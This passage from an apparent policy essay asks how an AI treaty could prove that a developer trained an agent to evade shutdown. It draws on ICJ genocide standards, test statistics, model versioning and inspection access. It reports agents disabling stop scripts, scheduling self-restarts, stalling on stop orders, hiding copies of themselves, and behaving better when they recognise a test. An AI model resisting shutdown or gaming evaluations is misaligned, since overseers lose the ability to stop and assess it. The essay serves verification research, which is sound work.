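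The court applied this test again on 19 November 2026, when it held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya in 2017. This was the first time it had held a state responsible for committing genocide. Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) reports that the court kept both the "only reasonable inference" test and the requirement that evidence be "fully conclusive". Myanmar argued that the evidence pointed to other aims: fighting insurgents, displacing people and collective punishment. The court considered the evidence as a whole, including attacks on children, the selective targeting of Rohingya villages and hate speech sponsored by the military, and found that none of these aims reasonably explained it. Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) reports that the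 scale and methods of the violence went beyond what an intention to punish could explain.

The ICJ's judgment against Myanmar would help an accuser under a purpose clause. The court said that genocidal intent can exist alongside another aim, such as defeating insurgents. By the same reasoning, a company that trained its agent to ignore stop orders could not defend itself by proving that it also wanted more sales. The court also drew inferences more freely where Myanmar controlled the evidence or had kept investigators out. An AI tribunal could do the same if a company had deleted its training logs. But Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026) points out that Myanmar's lack of cooperation did not reverse the burden of proof.

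Even so, the intent test would excuse many developers. If three of the 10,000 exercises in a company's robustness training reward the agent for continuing after a signed stop order, someone may have mislabelled them, and the accuser has not ruled that out. If 1,000 do, and a manager asked for more after seeing the results, a mistake is no longer a reasonable explanation. But if the agent learned evasion from a reward for finishing tasks, the developer had no aim of teaching it, and a test of intent should not find one.

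There are good reasons not to copy the genocide test into an AI treaty. The court demands conclusive proof because genocide is such a grave accusation. Before the ruling, Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) argued that the court's standards are designed to make findings of genocide rare. Even in the Myanmar case, the six dissenting judges thought the majority had weakened the test and had not excluded reasonable alternatives. An AI treaty should catch dangerous training early, and the consequence of a violation might be no worse than an order to retrain a model. In such cases, a tribunal could ask whether evasion was more likely than not one of the company's aims, and keep the stricter test for accusations that a government had ordered the training.

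The court is also slow. The Gambia filed its case in November 2019 and waited seven years for judgment. An AI company might replace its model a dozen times in that period. Scher and colleagues' draft would give an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. A tribunal could hardly reach conclusive findings about intent in five days, but it could order a company to stop a training run during the investigation.

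### How many runs prove a breach

Under the effect clause, inspectors need access to the model, agreed test conditions and agreed scoring. The parties should settle the conditions and scoring before anyone is accused, because afterwards each side will know which choices favour it. It is easy to score whether a process ended within 30 seconds, but an agent could stop on time after scheduling a task to restart itself, so inspectors would also have to examine what it left behind.

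A test that finds no evasion is stronger evidence when it includes more runs. After 300 runs without evasion, the true rate could still be close to 1 per cent, because an agent that evades 1 per cent of shutdown orders has about a 4.9 per cent chance of passing them all (0.99³⁰⁰). An agent that evades one order in 1,000 would pass the same test about three times in four. Inspectors would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it at least once, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

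If the treaty allows a small rate of evasion, catching the agent once does not prove a breach. With a limit of 1 per cent, and 95 per cent confidence required of whichever side has to prove its case, the results divide as follows:

| Number of runs | Evasions that show the rate is below 1% | Evasions that settle nothing | Evasions that show the rate is above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1 to 6 | 7 or more |
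| 3,000 | 20 or fewer | 21 to 39 | 40 or more |

With 300 runs, the accuser could prove a violation only about 40 per cent of the time if the agent evades 2 per cent of orders, twice the limit. If the agent evades 0.5 per cent, half the limit, inspectors could clear its developer only about 22 per cent of the time. With 3,000 runs, the accuser could nearly always prove the violation in the first case, and inspectors could clear the developer about nine times in ten in the second. If each run lasts two hours and inspectors can run 100 copies of the agent at once, all 3,000 runs would take two and a half days.

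This arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent, but test designers can easily mistake related runs for independent ones. Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tested whether models accept being stopped or modified, using 30 questions with six paraphrases each. Kaplan treats the questions, not the 180 paraphrases, as the independent units because a model tends to answer paraphrases of the same question alike. If the correlation between those answers were 0.5, the 180 paraphrases would carry about as much information as 51 independent questions. The same applies to stop orders repeated in a single scenario.

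Kaplan also recommends testing the same model twice before comparing it with anything else. Any gap between the two results shows how much of an apparent change could be noise. In Kaplan's experiments, most of the noise came from variation in the model's answers rather than from the AI judge that scored them, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have. Inspectors who accuse a developer of making an agent worse would need this kind of check, or the developer could blame the difference on chance.

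### Disputes about prompts and versions

Even with enough runs, the two sides could disagree about whether the test was fair. In Google DeepMind's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once in either 7 or 100 per cent of runs, depending on what its instructions said about shutdown. An accuser would prefer to leave such instructions out, as many customers do, while the developer would prefer to include the clearest version. The parties could avoid the argument by testing both ways and setting a limit for each.

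They would also have to agree on the model's settings during the test. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on mixtures of correct and subtly harmful medical advice, then measured its behaviour on other subjects. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice until 90 per cent of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. The study measured chat answers, not attempts to evade a real shutdown. But customers often switch reasoning off to save money, so an agent that passed the inspectors' test with reasoning on could fail under the settings a customer uses.

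The developer might also say that the accuser tested the wrong version. Companies update a model without changing its name. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same access name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. So if a rival government found evasion in March and inspectors found none in June, both findings could be correct.

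Anti-doping laboratories split each athlete's sample between two sealed bottles and keep the second in case of a dispute. An AI developer could similarly keep a sealed copy of every released model and give the inspectorate a fingerprint of its weights, which would let inspectors confirm that they had the right copy without seeing the weights. The sealed record should include the software and standing instructions used with the model, because the same weights can behave differently in another system.

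### Models that recognise a test

Even a fair test of the right version can mislead inspectors if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), twelve models judged whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. They scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each scored higher than the older models tested from the same company. The scores also depended on the details of the comparison. In one experiment, for example, every model rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, so a pool with many of those transcripts could change the ranking.

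A model that recognises a test may still behave as usual, and the evidence conflicts on how often it does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing a model's written thoughts about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, and another in which doing so had at most a small effect on open-weight models' answers. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing such thoughts made Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more in some cases. It also warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in writing. Inspectors therefore cannot establish that a model was unaware of a test just by searching the transcripts for the word "test".

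Running more tests does not help if a model behaves differently in tests than in real use. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, give the example of a model that schemes in 5 per cent of tests and 25 per cent of real use. If the limit is 10 per cent, the model passes. Another 3,000 tests of the same kind would only measure the 5 per cent more precisely. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend comparing how often the same behaviour occurs in conditions that look like a test and in conditions that look like ordinary use.

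For shutdown, logs of real stop orders would provide part of that comparison. If customers order an agent to stop a million times a week, inspectors could check a sample of the logs for commands that ran after the order. The logs would not show whether an agent had hidden a copy of itself elsewhere, but they would show stalling, which was much more common than open refusal in the tests by Biyani and colleagues.

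Test recognition could also help an accused developer. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly because it thinks actions in a simulation have no consequences. A developer could argue that its agent disabled the script only because it took the exercise for a puzzle. This argument is strong if the treaty forbids systems that evade shutdown in ordinary use. If the treaty instead forbids evasion under listed test conditions, the argument is weak and a breach is much easier to prove, because the agent did evade under those conditions, whatever it took them to be.

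A test that finds no evasion is easier to challenge than one that observes it. Kaplan reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. If this happened in a treaty inspection, the parties would need a rule for what to do next. They could keep the model off the market until it passed more realistic tests, or allow it to be sold until someone proved a breach.

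### What the developer should have expected

To prove a case under the foreseeability clause, the accuser has to show what people knew before the training began. Published research is the easiest evidence to use because papers have dates. It is harder to show that a developer should have taken an experiment on another developer's model as a warning about its own. The accuser's expert would stress that both developers rewarded finished tasks and interrupted some runs, while the accused company's expert would stress the differences in size, data and tools.

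The company's own measurements are better evidence. If the third version of its agent disabled stop scripts in 4 per cent of interrupted runs, and the company trained the fourth version with the same rewards, it can hardly claim to be surprised when the fourth version does the same. Other companies' disclosures can also be evidence against it. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. A competitor could reasonably have assumed that such data was safe before that disclosure, but a careful one would have tested for the effect afterwards.

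If a company ran no tests, inspectors can run them themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes re-running part of a model's training to check that its developer used an agreed specification of how it should behave. Inspectors could adapt this by training ten small models with the company's reward rule and exercises. If eight learned to disable their stop scripts, the company could have discovered the danger with a similarly small experiment. If none did, that would be strong but not conclusive evidence in the company's defence, because a large model may learn things that a small one does not.

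International courts already make judgments of this kind about states. In the Myanmar case, according to Akin, the ICJ held that the duty to prevent genocide begins once a state knows, or "should normally have been aware", of a serious risk. This suggests that a tribunal can decide what someone should have known without proof of what they actually knew. But the warning signs of genocide are easier for judges to understand than a paper on reinforcement learning, so an AI tribunal would depend more on expert witnesses.

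### What a rival state would have to see

The purpose clause requires access to documents and people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* explains that training code and records of computing use are small enough that inspectors could examine them on one personal computer while a company representative watched, whereas examining weights usually requires a computing cluster. The documents are still sensitive, because a rival that learned how a company rewards its agents could copy the method. Interviews are even harder to keep confidential, because inspectors will remember what engineers tell them. Scher suggests having an AI system search the code and report only possible violations, which would protect secrets if both sides trusted the system.

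Testing for a breach of the effect clause requires access to the weights and computing time, but inspectors need not see or keep the weights. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the treaty's technical body tests models at its own facilities or on monitored clusters, and other governments receive at most a summary of the results unless the body's director sees a danger of human extinction. If the model is on sale, a rival government can begin without permission by buying access, running its own tests with stop orders and attaching the logs to its complaint. It cannot test a model that a laboratory keeps for internal use until the laboratory's government cooperates.

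The foreseeability clause could require the most access, because inspectors may need the company's past test results, its reward rule, interviews with its staff and enough computing power to repeat some of the training.

Tests from the outside also cannot show whether a model is hiding an objective, however much computing time evaluators have. As Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as one that never had it. They want evaluators to have access to models' internal activity as well. In one study they cite, simple classifiers that read this activity caught at least 95 per cent of deceptive responses, with false alarms on 1 per cent of honest ones. Outside evaluators do not normally have the access such tools require. An accuser would not need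 these tools to prove evasion under listed conditions, but a government might want them before it relied on another country's clean results.

An inspectorate also needs access when a state is unwilling to grant it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another party's territory, which that party cannot refuse, but Scher notes that no state has ever used this power. Scher and colleagues' draft requires access to a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect it, but that decision needs consensus in an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own laboratories, which are the ones that most need inspecting.

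### The burden of proof and how to show innocence

International courts normally expect the accuser to prove its case. Who bears this burden determines the outcome of every case in the middle column of the table of test results. If an agent evades four stop orders in 300, an accuser cannot prove that the rate is above 1 per cent, so the agent stays on sale. But if the developer has to prove that the rate is below 1 per cent, it cannot do so with that result, and the agent stays off the market. Medicines regulators put the burden on the manufacturer before a drug goes on sale, and an AI treaty could do the same. After release, the burden could pass to whoever alleges a breach, because the developer would already have passed one full test.

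Putting the burden of proof on the developer is harder to justify under a purpose clause, because a company can test its agent but can't easily prove that none of its managers wanted evasion. This would be easier to prove if the company had filed its reward rule, its exercises and its reasons for them before training began. Scher argues that advance registration also makes violations harder to excuse. Either the reviewers approved something they should have refused, or the company did something it had not registered, which would be a serious breach. A company that followed its registered plan could point to the reviewers' approval.

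A developer accused under a foreseeability clause would submit its sealed forecast and the small tests it was based on. If the tests were reasonable and showed no evasion, the developer should win even if the finished agent regularly evades shutdown. Under the effect clause, the same developer would lose however good its records were, and could use them only to ask for a lighter penalty.

The developer's government could separately argue that it was diligent even if the company was not, and produce its law, its inspectors' reports and the orders it gave after earlier failures. The ICJ's treatment of Myanmar suggests that merely having institutions would not be enough. Akin reports that the court expected investigations to be prompt, thorough, effective, independent and impartial, and found that Myanmar's commissions, military processes and limited prosecutions fell short. According to Aceris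 Law, the court reserved "fully conclusive" proof for genocide and related acts, and required a high level of certainty suited to the seriousness of the accusation for claims about the duties to prevent and punish. An accuser may therefore find it easier to prove that a government failed to inspect its laboratories than that it had one of them train an agent that evades shutdown.

### A trial inspection

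Governments could find out which clause is easier to prove by holding a trial before they sign anything. The organisation that is preparing to verify the nuclear test ban did something similar in Jordan in 2014, when its inspectors spent several weeks searching for signs of an explosion that had never happened. An AI trial could use 40 small, isolated models, divided equally into four groups:

| How the laboratory trained the model | Evades shutdown | Obeys |
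|---|---|---|
| To evade shutdown | 10 models | 10 models |
| To finish ordinary tasks | 10 models | 10 models |

Only the organisers would know which model belonged to which group. To sort the models, laboratory staff would use them for ordinary office work for several weeks and switch them off at normal times, and the organisers would keep the logs. For half of the models, the laboratories would try to mislead the inspectors by describing evasion training as robustness training or by training the model to recognise common tests.

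One team of inspectors would receive documents and interviews and decide which models the purpose clause forbids. A second would receive sealed access to the models, with 3,000 runs per model, and decide which ones the effect clause forbids. A third would receive the laboratories' forecasts and earlier results, and enough computing power to repeat some of the training. The third team's verdicts would be harder to grade, so a panel of experts would have to decide beforehand which results a careful developer should have expected.

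The organisers would count missed violations, false accusations, days spent and trade secrets exposed. Twenty of the models would be lawful under the purpose clause and twenty under the effect clause. Even if a team accused none of its twenty lawful models, its true false-accusation rate could be as high as 14 per cent, so the trial could detect only large differences between the teams. The purpose clause would be easier to prove if the document team could still identify the deliberate training after the laboratories had tidied their files. The effect clause would be easier to prove if the testing team's verdicts matched the office logs, including for the models trained to recognise a test.
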